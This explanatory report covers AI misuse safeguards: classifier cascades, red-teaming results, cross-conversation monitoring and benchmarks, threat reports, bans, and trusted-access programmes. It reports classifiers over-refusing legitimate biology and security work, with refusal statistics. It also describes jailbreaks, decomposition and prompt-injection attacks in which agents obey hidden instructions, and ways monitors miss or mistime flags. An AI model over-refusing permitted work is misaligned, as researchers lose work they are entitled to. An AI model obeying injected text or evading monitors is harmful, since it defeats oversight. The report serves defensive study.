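In the final design, the probe monitors every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. For those exchanges, the system takes a weighted average of the probe's raw score (0.55) and the classifier's (0.45), and blocks the answer if the result is too high. Anthropic ran this system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic throughout December 2025 as a shadow deployment, in which the system records what it would have blocked without affecting users.

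| Design | Computing cost (old design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per thousand queries | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Production system with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

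The clearest result is that the production system uses about one fortieth as much computing power as the exchange classifier. If the old design in the table used about as much as the system published in 2025, which added 23% to the computing power needed to run the model, the new one adds less than 1%.

Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 2025 system's 0.38%, but their own rebuilt version of the old design refused only 0.073%, so the improvement is smaller than that comparison suggests. The exchange classifier and the cascade both refused slightly less than the final system.

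The evidence on attacks is encouraging but limited. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. None of their attacks worked on all eight questions. At the old design's failure rate, 198,000 queries would have produced between three and four failures on average, with about a one-in-nine chance of one or none, so luck could explain part of the difference. For the cascade and production system campaigns, Anthropic also replaced half of the questions, gave participants sample questions with the grading criteria, and raised the top reward to $35,000. These changes should have made attacks easier to find, which counts in favour of the newer designs.

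The paper also reports that ordinary software bugs could work as jailbreaks. Even a perfect classifier cannot block traffic that bypasses it because of a configuration error.

### What other developers run

OpenAI uses similar components in a different arrangement. It introduced activation classifiers in an earlier system card, *GPT-5.6*. Like Anthropic's probe, they work from the model's internal activations, and they also cover the riskier uses of Astra. When a classifier detects signs of a harmful answer, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while another model checks it, then resumes or ends the answer. If the second check corrects a false alarm, the user has only a short wait.

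A two-tier monitor also scans all Astra conversations. A fast classifier first checks whether the text is about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it is, a model that OpenAI calls a safety reasoner identifies the answer's threat category, if any, and blocks high-risk answers. Unlike Anthropic's probe, which checks for harm from the start, the fast classifier mainly checks the topic. A topic is easier to recognise than a harmful intention, but this approach sends a good deal of harmless text about biology to the safety reasoner, which is more expensive to run.

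SecureBio, an outside nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested Astra and its safeguards with requests they should refuse and others they should answer. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 82.9% of the harmful requests, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and allowed 95.3% of the benign ones, down from 99%. About one in six harmful requests still received a substantive answer, though such answers can vary widely in how dangerous they are.

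Four private red-teaming companies found no jailbreak of Astra that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own automated searches did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and the company added further mitigations in response. These searches had access to the model's reasoning and the safeguards' internal policies, which real attackers lack. OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind, and aims to make them slow and expensive to find.

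Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) describes a mixture of automated systems and human review after launch. Google researchers have also developed activation probes for Gemini. xAI's April model card describes a prompt filter that refuses almost all direct requests for restricted chemical and biological knowledge. Anthropic's experience suggests that direct requests are easier to block, since attacks got past its old design by being indirect.

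Some checks use little enough compute to run on every conversation but are too imprecise to block anything. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which Claude rates the safety of a conversation right after answering. On Fable 5, these ratings flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, with a false-positive rate of 1%. A blocking system that wrongly stopped 1% of harmless exchanges would refuse about twenty times as much as Anthropic's production classifiers do. Anthropic instead uses the ratings to find misuse after it has happened and to improve its other classifiers.

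### Broader filters for more capable models

Constitutional Classifiers++ covers a small set of weapons topics. When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it decided the model was too capable for such narrow protection. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* describes classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation. When a classifier flags a request, the conversation continues, but the request goes to a weaker model, at first Claude Opus 4.8, and the user receives a notice. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

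That figure can't be compared directly with the 0.05% for the weapons classifiers, because one is based on sessions and the other on queries. Still, Anthropic chose the broader coverage deliberately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company's classifiers have a "safety margin", a band of requests that are blocked even though they are probably harmless. With this margin, a small classifier error or a minor jailbreak is more likely to let through something harmless than something dangerous. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier release.

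Amazon researchers soon found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit one. On 12 June, after learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It argued that the bypass had breached only the safety margin, since much weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and produce the same demonstration.

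By the end of the month, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and the government had lifted the controls. The classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

Anthropic and partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since proposed rating jailbreaks by how much capability they add beyond existing tools, how many harmful tasks they work for, how little effort they take to turn into an attack, and how easily others can find them. The Amazon bypass would probably score low on added capability, which a count of successful attacks doesn't measure.

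### Researchers refused by mistake

An average refusal rate doesn't show which users are refused. If a system blocked 0.05% of all requests, and every blocked request came from virologists, who sent 0.1% of all requests, half of the virologists' requests would be blocked.

Fable 5 came close to this situation in biology, where Anthropic blocked almost all queries at launch. The company uses captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, to show why legitimate requests are hard to tell from harmful ones. To develop the drug, scientists isolated the components of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash. A request for help with such work could look much like a request for help with a poison.

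By August, the retrained classifier had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. People trying to understand a lab result, people studying for an exam and doctors with clinical questions benefited most. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

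Anthropic made a larger concession to security researchers in September. Its *Made with Fable 5.1* said users of the company's coding tool would see about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards, both because the classifiers had become more precise and because Anthropic now allowed the model to look for software vulnerabilities. A researcher whose program crashes on a certain file can ask Fable 5.1 to find the flaw, but a request for working exploit code still goes to an Opus model. The safeguards also remained more likely to trigger than those on Claude Opus 5, because Anthropic kept a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1, the more capable model.

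Anthropic's main reply to frustrated researchers is that waiting for a more precise classifier would have been worse, because it would have delayed the model for everybody by weeks or months, and that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. It adds that an answer from a weaker model is better than a refusal. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, a commentary from the time of the launch, called the filters "quite sensitive" and frustrating, but accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use them and was acting consistently. It was more critical of a less prominent safeguard concerning frontier language model development.

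The argument about delay is a good one for most users, who got a better model sooner. It is less convincing for biologists, who for now got the weaker model in their own field. It also doesn't justify keeping the filters this broad indefinitely, and Anthropic doesn't claim that it does.

OpenAI warned before Astra's release that the model's safeguards would cause more friction than it ultimately intends. It expected them to slow, pause or stop some legitimate work, including long agent tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. In OpenAI's tests of defensive security work, some tasks called for a proof-of-concept exploit, which defenders use to confirm that a flaw is real. Astra completed 2.4% of these tasks with the standard safeguards and 92% with the settings for vetted defenders.

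Both companies therefore direct professionals to trusted access, which can restore much of what the public filters block. Not everyone the filters block by mistake can get it. OpenAI's cybersecurity programme accepts individuals, but its biology programme is for organisations, so a biologist who works alone has to use the public version.

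## Detecting misuse across conversations and accounts

A classifier that blocks answers must work within seconds, usually from a single conversation. That is enough when a request is dangerous in itself. Other misuse can be recognised only by comparing many messages, sessions or accounts, so developers also search their stored records for it.

### Harm that no single conversation shows

In April 2026 a China-based studio was running a network of more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. About three quarters of the profiles were personas played by Claude. Over two weeks Anthropic found more than 4,700 of these personas, which had talked to at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and the deception was "not visible from inside any exchange". Flirting with a fictional character is harmless if both sides know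 it is fiction, but the studio defrauded its customers, who paid to keep chatting, by telling them the profiles were human.

Influence campaigns raise a similar difficulty, because they can consist of several hundred political comments from invented people, each of which looks like an ordinary opinion on its own. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a cluster of accounts, probably from China, that wrote prompts in Simplified Chinese and repeatedly asked for social media content in English and Chinese. A translator or marketing assistant might also make these requests repeatedly.

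Users can also split a harmful project into parts that look innocent separately, which researchers call decomposition. For example, people often ask coding assistants for a login page or a program that sends emails, but together these make up most of a phishing kit, a set of tools for tricking people into handing over their passwords.

To catch such cases, a developer needs stateful monitoring, which judges a message together with earlier messages, sessions or linked accounts. A stateless monitor keeps no information from one check to the next.

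### From logs to an investigator

Developers detect misuse across conversations and accounts in different ways, but they typically start from logs. A log entry might hold the prompt, the answer, any tool calls, the account and the time. A developer that stores nothing can still block answers as they happen, but it cannot review past activity. To hide the content of its customers' requests, one platform that Anthropic investigated sent them through a zero-data-retention service, under which the developer keeps no prompts or answers.

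A model then scores the stored conversations. It can take longer than a real-time classifier, and it judges the finished conversation. Since a high score leads only to a closer look, the developer can also use checks too imprecise for blocking, such as Claude's ratings of its own conversations.

Next, a language model writes a short summary of each interaction. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one session, and a few sentences on what the user wanted and what the agent did are much easier to compare across sessions than the full records. A second round describes what all the summaries from one account have in common. Two hundred summaries that each mention a short comment about an election might become a single line stating that the account is used to write comments in the voices of many different people. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* calls this hierarchical summarisation.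 Employees also read less private text as a result. The weakness of this method is that the model must choose what to leave out before anyone knows which details will matter.

The developer can then group accounts that seem to belong together, perhaps because they share a payment card or network address, or send similar prompts at similar times. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, mention an earlier design that clusters transcripts across accounts and escalates the suspicious clusters. They themselves found in August that a monitor with no way to link accounts cannot tell whether matching requests come from one group that pools the answers or from unrelated users.

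Even a correctly identified account may have more than one user. Anthropic found that an account that had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a matter of days was a reseller's relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers. In another case, a French-speaking hacktivist worked entirely through stolen API keys and rotated them so that the traffic blended in with the legitimate owners' traffic. An account-level summary would combine unrelated customers' work in the first case and mix the attacker's requests with the victim's in the second.

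The remaining cases go into a queue for human investigators, ideally with the most serious and best-supported first. Investigators can read the underlying conversations, compare them with websites and social media, and decide whether to close the case, collect more evidence or act against the accounts. Some cases reach investigators by other routes. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) reports that the investigation of a Cambodia-based group began with a lead from WhatsApp, whose staff had seen a different part of the operation.

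### Why most first alarms are false

The queue needs several stages in front of it because harmful conversations are rare. The following figures are illustrative, since nobody knows the true ones. Suppose that people have 100 million conversations a day with a developer's models, and that 1,000 of these are harmful. The first monitor has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.05%. Each day it flags

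- 1,000 × 0.90 = 900 harmful conversations
- 99,999,000 × 0.0005 ≈ 50,000 harmless conversations

Of the 50,900 conversations the monitor flags, 900 are harmful, a precision of about 1.8%. At five minutes per conversation, the developer would need about 530 people working eight-hour days to read them all. For a single monitor with the same recall to reach 50% precision, its false-positive rate would have to fall to about nine in a million.

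Adding a second stage is easier. Suppose a slower, more careful model reads the flagged conversations and keeps 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones.

| Illustrative example | Harmful | Harmless | Precision | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations in a day | 1,000 | 99,999,000 | 0.001% | – |
| After the first stage | 900 | 50,000 | 1.8% | 90% |
| After the second stage | 810 | 500 | 62% | 81% |

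Fourteen people could now read the whole queue, and most of the conversations in it would be harmful. But the developer would miss 190 harmful conversations a day instead of 100, because the second stage discards some that the first stage correctly flagged and cannot recover any that the first stage missed.

In odds, the same calculation takes one line, with a factor of recall ÷ false-positive rate for each stage:

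- (1 ÷ 99,999) × (0.90 ÷ 0.0005) × (0.90 ÷ 0.01) ≈ 1.62

The first stage multiplies the odds that a conversation is harmful by 1,800, and the second multiplies them by 90. After both stages, the queue contains about 1.62 harmful conversations for every harmless one, which gives the 62% harmful share in the table.

Multiplying the stages' rates in this way assumes that their errors are independent, which is optimistic. If the first model wrongly flags a novelist's murder scene or a virologist's protocol, the second probably will too. If the second stage kept 10% of the false flags instead of 1%, it would pass on 5,000 harmless conversations, and precision would drop to about 14%. Correlation can also help a little, because the harmful conversations that the first stage caught are likely to be the more obvious ones, so the second stage might keep more than 90% of them.

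A rule that waits for a second flag on an account can find persistent misusers even with a rather weak monitor. If an account has ten harmless conversations and the false-positive rate is the same 0.05%, the chance that the monitor wrongly flags at least two of them is only about one in 90,000. If an account has ten harmful conversations, each so ambiguous that the monitor has just a 30% chance of flagging it, the monitor will still flag two or more about 85% of the time. These figures again assume independent errors, but a virologist whose work triggers a false flag today will probably trigger another tomorrow. The rule also does not catch someone who needs only one answer.

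### Flagging harm at the right moment

Recall and precision don't measure when in a conversation a flag comes. For an agent that can send emails and move files, a flag after the last step may be too late to prevent anything. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, by the Oxford researchers Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (October 2026), tests whether monitors flag harm at the right time. The benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work.

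The benchmark covers two kinds of attack. In a decomposition attack, the user splits a harmful goal into three to thirteen requests. In a prompt injection attack, the user is innocent, but somebody else hides an instruction in an email or another tool result, and the agent obeys it as though it came from the user. The benchmark also includes harmless transcripts for comparison, harmful transcripts with unrelated harmless requests mixed in, and 1,644 "refusal twins", which start like a harmful transcript but end with the agent refusing.

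To define the right moment, Pramod and Oxford colleagues look at the agent's actions rather than at the words sent to it. They give each harmful transcript τ a **harm window**:

- W(τ) = [E(τ), O_exec(τ)]

E is the first message in which the agent commits to anything harmful. O_exec is the step that carries out the overall goal, normally the first tool call after the agent commits to that goal. In one example, an agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25. It then collects the passwords that come back and emails the stolen data to the attacker with a tool call at message 68. A first flag anywhere from message 25 to message 68 earns full credit. A flag at message 1 would interrupt an agent that had done nothing wrong, and a flag at message 71 would come after the theft.

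The monitor gives suspicion scores from 1 to 10 as the transcript unfolds. Its first flag, t*, is the first message whose score reaches a chosen threshold θ, and t* is infinite if no score does. The aim is to choose the monitor and the threshold that

- maximise P(t* ∈ W(τ) | τ is harmful), subject to P(t* < ∞ | τ is harmless) ≤ α

The monitor should raise its first flag inside the window as often as possible while flagging at most a share α of harmless transcripts. The researchers set α at 10%.

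They tested 17 monitor configurations. The table shows four of them, all using the open-weight model Gemma 4. AUC is the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful transcript a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so random guessing would give 0.5. "In window" is the share of harmful transcripts whose first flag falls inside the harm window.

| What the monitor judges | Decomposition: AUC | Recall | In window | Injection: AUC | Recall | In window |
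|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message alone | 0.90 | 78% | 33% | 0.92 | 82% | 62% |
| The intent of the whole conversation | 0.96 | 96% | 17% | 0.52 | – | – |
| The agent's current action, given the whole conversation | 0.95 | 94% | 43% | 0.99 | 100% | 95% |
| Quotations that another model picks from the conversation | 0.95 | 93% | 50% | 0.99 | 100% | 90% |

The monitor that judged the intent of the whole conversation had the best AUC on decomposition but failed on injection, where no threshold kept its false-positive rate below 63%. This is probably because the harmful and harmless injection transcripts both contain the malicious instruction and differ only in whether the agent follows it. Asking the monitor about the agent's action fixed the problem and barely reduced performance on decomposition.

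Timing was much harder. On decomposition, even the best configuration placed its first flag inside the window only half the time. That figure overstates performance because the researchers chose the threshold on the same transcripts they used for scoring. When they set the threshold in advance on separate transcripts, the in-window share fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

Almost all of the badly timed flags came too early, often at preparatory steps that did no harm themselves. A monitor that halts an agent on an early flag may be stopping legitimate work, but if the conversation did turn harmful, the flag is still useful to an investigator who reads the log the next day.

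In the refusal twins, where the agent refused at the first harmful step, the monitors that judged actions still flagged 28 to 48% of the transcripts on most models. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false positives because the agent did nothing harmful. A developer looking for dangerous users might still want these transcripts flagged, since a refused request can be the first sign of a larger operation.

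The benchmark also allows a false-positive rate of 10%, which is far higher than a large service could use. That is 200 times the rate of the first monitor in the illustrative example, and 200 times the share of real traffic that Anthropic's production weapons classifiers refused. The comparison with Anthropic is loose because the benchmark counts whole transcripts, while Anthropic counts queries on a few topics, but the gap is too wide to be explained by this difference. With 100 million conversations a day, a 10% rate would mean 10 million false alarms, and about one flag in 10,000 would be correct. The benchmark could not easily test a stricter limit because it has only 583 harmless decomposition transcripts, so a single false alarm already amounts to almost 0.2%.

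Gemma also wrote all the agents' messages and the tools' replies, and language models labelled where the harm began in the decomposition transcripts. Two models chose exactly the same message in 67.5% of the 40 transcripts checked. The ranking of the methods is therefore more useful than the absolute scores. Pramod and colleagues warn against treating the high AUCs as evidence that these monitors are ready for real traffic.

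### Adding up what a user has obtained

Each Oxford transcript covers a single session, but a user can open a new session at any time, and the model then starts without any information from the previous one. In August, Isak and Dressman (2026) proposed in *Magnet* to keep a running list of what each user has obtained.

For each kind of attack, experts first write down the components that an attacker would need. Phishing, for instance, might require a form that captures passwords, an email template and instructions for hosting a website. After every session a language model reads only the assistant's side of the conversation and marks each component on the list with 1 if the assistant supplied it and 0 if it did not. The result for session j is a row of ones and zeros, vⱼ. Magnet combines the rows with a logical OR:

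- V = v₁ ∨ v₂ ∨ … ∨ vₙ

A position in V is 1 if it was 1 in any session. If the first session gives 1000, the second 0010 and the third 1000, V is 1010, meaning the user has two of the four components. The system flags the user when V includes at least a chosen fraction of the components for any attack. An investigator can then see which components the user has, which is more informative than a score alone.

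Isak and Dressman leave the user's stated intent out of this count because anyone can claim to be a student with a class project. The model's output is harder to disguise. They suggest treating intent as a separate signal, which a developer can weigh differently for different customers.

A test on 336 scenarios compared Magnet with two other detectors. The first judged each session separately, and 96.2% of its flags were correct, but it found only 44.6% of the attacks. The second picked the 20 most suspicious messages from the user's whole history, judged them together, and found 72.0% of the attacks. Magnet found 75.0%, and about 95% of its flags were correct. Most of the improvement thus came from looking across sessions at all. If half of the scenarios were attacks, Magnet found only about five more of them than the second detector did.

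In one further test, the researchers filled the history with repeated messages, and Magnet held up better than the second detector. At 25 repetitions, the second detector's recall fell from 59% to 43%, while Magnet's fell from 73% to 66%. But the results in between were erratic, and the second detector did better at 15 repetitions. According to the paper's introduction, harmless sessions also weaken the second detector, but none of the detectors lost much when the researchers added such sessions in the experiment.

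Magnet's precision would be much lower in ordinary use. On an evenly divided test set of 336, its high precision corresponds to a false-positive rate of about 3.6%. If one user in 10,000 were a misuser, that rate would mean flagging well over 400 innocent people for each misuser it caught. The rate could also be worse on real users, because the total of collected components never goes down. A web developer who builds login pages in March and newsletter software in June collects the same components as a fraudster, and the harmless half of the test came from public chat logs and failed attacks rather than from years of professional work. Letting old components expire would help the developer, but it would also help an attacker who spreads requests over a long period.

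The tests covered phishing and one improvised weapon. The system can detect only attacks that an expert has already broken down into components, and it treats each user ID as one person. Isak and Dressman suggest linking activity by payment method, device or network address instead, but they did not test this.

### What investigators have found

Developers' threat reports show what such monitoring finds. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian influence campaign. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the Russian operators had set up a fake research centre in Latin America. They hired local researchers who apparently didn't know who they were working for, and much of what the centre published was the researchers' own work. ChatGPT's output for the campaign included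 forged "leaked" documents and scripts for audio recordings.

However, the Russians mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that this shortcut helped get them caught. The reports described the whole operation, including the parts that involved no AI. A classifier that looked only for propaganda in the model's answers could have missed much of this evidence.

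Such paperwork is sometimes inaccurate. OpenAI found that the operators had taken credit for events they had nothing to do with, so its investigators could not assume the logs were accurate.

The Iranian operators made more direct use of the model. They invented seven journalists, polished long articles with ChatGPT and placed nearly 100 of them in about a dozen outlets. Each request was for help with an article or a pitch to an editor, which thousands of real journalists also ask for. The deception became clear from the invented authors and the accounts behind them. OpenAI thought the activity looked like the work of a commercial firm but could not identify the firm.

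According to Anthropic's September report, a real-time classifier blocked a request in May for help with a grant application. The proposed research would make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Because the application named a military research institute, Anthropic investigated further and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer its services.

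The platform had used zero data retention to hide its customers' prompts, but its developers did their own programming with Claude through other accounts that the arrangement didn't cover. Investigators could therefore see how the platform worked and that it was designed to send a competitor's model any requests that Claude would refuse. The operator returned within days of being banned.

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of which were ordinary civilian science.

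Google can also investigate from the victim's side, where investigators may find an attacker's tools and instructions whichever model the attacker used. Its Threat Intelligence Group draws on Gemini, its own research and the work of Mandiant, which helps organisations respond to break-ins. The group's November report covers misuse of other companies' AI tools as well as Gemini. According to CyberInsider, the group's tracker for the third quarter of 2026 described a criminal who used several cooperating AI agents to build and launch a large password-stealing operation in under six hours.

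### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can check the effects of a campaign more easily than its connection to a model. The Russian operators claimed to have posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis. The public record includes a Peruvian outlet's report of one such event and a Polish member of the European Parliament's reaction to a news story about it.

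OpenAI did not name the outlets that published the Iranian articles, but journalists identified some of them. NBC News found at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors in the Middle East Monitor, which has since removed the author pages. Posts by another fake author were still on the US site Daily Kos when NPR asked about them.

For cyberattacks, developers often publish "indicators of compromise", such as web domains and network addresses that the attackers used. Other security teams can search their own systems for these. Independent investigations sometimes overlap. Anthropic described Russian-speaking spies who redirected hotel guests' internet traffic to their own servers, and Microsoft had published a report on the same method in July. Microsoft's report supports Anthropic's account of the attack, but it does not show how much of the work Claude did.

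Only the developer holds the records that show the prompts, link the accounts and support attributing them to one group. OpenAI says the evidence suggests a connection between the fake research centre and a Russian organisation called Politology, or La Compania, but readers have to rely on its account of that evidence. Anthropic's biology cases are even harder to check because Anthropic names neither the researchers nor their institutes. It shared its findings on the chikungunya case with government authorities and the other AI companies affected, who may be able to compare them with their own records.

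## Suspending accounts, checking identity and restricting access

When a monitor or an investigator connects suspicious activity to an account, the developer has to decide how to respond to the person using it. Clifford lists a warning, a temporary reduction in access and a ban as possible responses to someone whose requests a filter keeps blocking.

### From a flag to a penalty

Penalties should be more severe when the evidence is stronger, because flags are often wrong. In the worked example of a monitoring queue, a developer that banned everyone whose conversation was still flagged after two checks could lock out 500 innocent people a day. If it sent their next requests to a weaker model instead, those people would get poorer answers for a while but keep their accounts.

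According to its help pages, OpenAI may block or slow a suspicious cybersecurity request, or pass it to a fallback model and tell the user that access is temporarily limited. Suspending the account is harsher but still gives the model's developer time to investigate. A permanent ban makes most sense when the evidence is strong, or when a single further answer could do serious harm.

Human reviewers are most useful just before a penalty that is hard to undo, because they may notice, for example, that an apparent attacker is a novelist. However, they can't review every case. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that the company issued 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day. At five minutes each, reviewing them all would take more than 650 people working eight-hour days. Software must therefore make most of these decisions, and an appeal may be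 the first time a person looks at the case.

### Bans, appeals and mistakes

Anthropic has published its totals since 2024. The older figures come from the February 2025, August 2025 and January 2026 editions. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Successful appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
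| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, and Anthropic does not explain the increase alongside the figures. The number of bans differs from the number of misusers because Anthropic also bans people for breaking its terms of service or signing up from a country it doesn't serve, and because one operator with a thousand disposable accounts adds a thousand to the total.

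The number of wrongful bans is even less certain. Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, or 0.37% of all bans in that half-year. If the bans that nobody appealed were wrong as often as appealed bans were overturned, about 1.2 million bans would have been wrongful. That estimate is probably far too high, because spammers with disposable accounts have little reason to appeal. The 42,000 figure is probably too low, because some innocent people give up and reviewers sometimes uphold mistaken bans.

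OpenAI and Google do not appear to publish comparable totals, so outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic's rise in successful appeals reflects careless bans, more generous reviewers or a change across the industry.

A banned Claude user can appeal by logging in to the account and filling in a form, which Anthropic passes to its Safeguards team. The company doesn't promise a deadline. People banned from the individual plans for breaking the usage policy can still log in to export their data or delete the account. Exporting lets them keep the work in their old conversations, but it doesn't help someone who needs the model for a job the next day. A ban on a company's account can also stop the work of employees who did nothing wrong.

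No AI Lockout, a campaign against wrongful bans, wants everyone who appeals to get a real review, a real reason and a way to regain access. It points out that a public complaint can sometimes make a company reconsider a ban, which favours people with an audience. But a detailed explanation also shows people who really are misusing the model what to avoid. The developer could still name the rule the user broke without revealing how it detected the violation.

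### Keeping banned users out

A banned person can open another account. The person who carried out the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026 had a second ChatGPT account after OpenAI closed the first. Some operators do this on a large scale. According to the news site Forkast, Anthropic has publicly alleged that roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts were used for distillation.

Developers can compare new accounts with closed ones, but the signals they compare vary in how easily a user can change them and how many innocent people share them. A new email address is free. A network address is easy to change, and blocking one could shut out a whole university. Payment cards and devices are harder to replace, but families share both and criminals use stolen cards. Location can also mislead, because a traveller or someone using a service that hides their location may appear to be in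 an unsupported country.

An identity document combined with a live photograph of its holder is much harder to replace. This check also burdens honest users more, because they have to hand over sensitive data, and some have no suitable document. Developers therefore have good reason to reserve such checks for riskier capabilities, where someone who returns after a suspension could do the most harm.

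Even a perfectly enforced ban covers only one company's models. The Frontier Model Forum lists information sharing and early warning systems among the ways developers can help others defend themselves. A warning might describe a new method of attack, list the web domains an operation used, or identify the people behind it. Naming a person does more to stop them than describing their method, but it exposes private data. If the name is wrong, other companies may ban the wrong person too, and a successful appeal to the first company won't automatically lift the other bans. A company that receives a name should therefore treat it as a reason to investigate, as OpenAI did with WhatsApp's lead about the Cambodian scam. Companies do not appear to publish figures on how often such warnings lead to bans.

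### Trusted access for security work

Developers can ask users to prove who they are before unlocking a risky capability, instead of penalising them after the fact. OpenAI began its trusted access programme for cybersecurity in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added more tiers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The programme is now called Daybreak. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes a similar scheme, which has had three tiers since October.

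| Tier | Who can join | Work it allows | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming vulnerabilities | Photo ID, sometimes a live selfie; business records for organisations |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised attacks on systems, writing exploits | Proof of relevant work, staff background checks |
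| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on power grids, flight systems or interbank transfers | In-depth review together with the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults, organisations, governments | Malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | For individuals: ID, paid plan, hardware security key |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced authorised security tests, vulnerability research | Review of the organisation and its planned work |

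The security researcher whose program crashes on a certain file could join Defense Access as an individual and confirm the flaw with Claude. To develop exploits, the researcher would need Red Team Access, which requires working for an approved organisation. OpenAI's current rules make a similar distinction by model. An individual in Daybreak Blue gets fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but the ordinary safeguards still apply on Astra. Daybreak Red also reduces refusals on Astra and gives access to a specialised model, GPT-5.6 Cyber. The newer GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval and accepts requests only from network addresses the customer has registered.

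An identity check confirms who applied for access, but someone else may use the account later. A thief who takes over a vetted account gets its privileges, which is why OpenAI required individual members to have a physical security key by 1 October. Anthropic requires organisations to replace API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December even Defense Access will not allow long-lived keys. For many of these precautions, though, Anthropic asks the organisation to attest that it has taken them.

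Checking someone's identity is also a poor way to judge their intentions. A qualified penetration tester (someone who attacks systems with the owner's permission to find their weaknesses) can take an illegal job. Anthropic therefore bans some uses in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data. It also requires members to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, unless their organisation is exempt. OpenAI decides separately whether a Daybreak customer may have zero data retention.

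Both companies can also withdraw access. Anthropic may restrict or remove it at its sole discretion when it sees activity that breaks its policies. OpenAI's individual members lose approval if they turn off the required account security, and must verify their identity again to regain it.

### Trusted access for biology

Biology programmes place more responsibility on the applicant's institution. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* accepts applications from organisations whose proposed research fits their mission. OpenAI checks the applicant's identity, affiliation and authority to apply. Approved uses include vaccine development, genomics, public health and laboratory support, but only as described in the application.

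The organisation must have a channel for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by its own staff, and a named person who oversees access to the programme. If it suspects misuse or unauthorised access, it must tell OpenAI within 24 hours. This reporting rule gives OpenAI information that monitoring conversations cannot, such as a supervisor's discovery that an employee has been running unapproved experiments. The rule works only if the organisation notices the problem and is willing to report its own failure.

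OpenAI adjusts monitoring of its specialised biology models to the level of access. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes a Discovery tier for everyday work such as analysing data and planning experiments, and a Research tier for frontier biology. Discovery members use an older model under stricter monitoring. Moving up to Research requires another review. OpenAI then monitors members less closely, even though some can use the more capable GPT-6 Rosalind Research. OpenAI thus relies more on vetting in the higher tier, which is reasonable only if the review is good at identifying people who will misuse the model.

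Anthropic's biology safeguards stay on in every tier of its cybersecurity scheme, so someone vetted for security work gets no extra help with biological viruses. This limit is sensible because skill and honesty in one field are weak evidence that someone needs dangerous knowledge in another. Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* mentions several verification programmes, each of which an organisation has to assign to particular workspaces.

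### Exclusion and concentrated power

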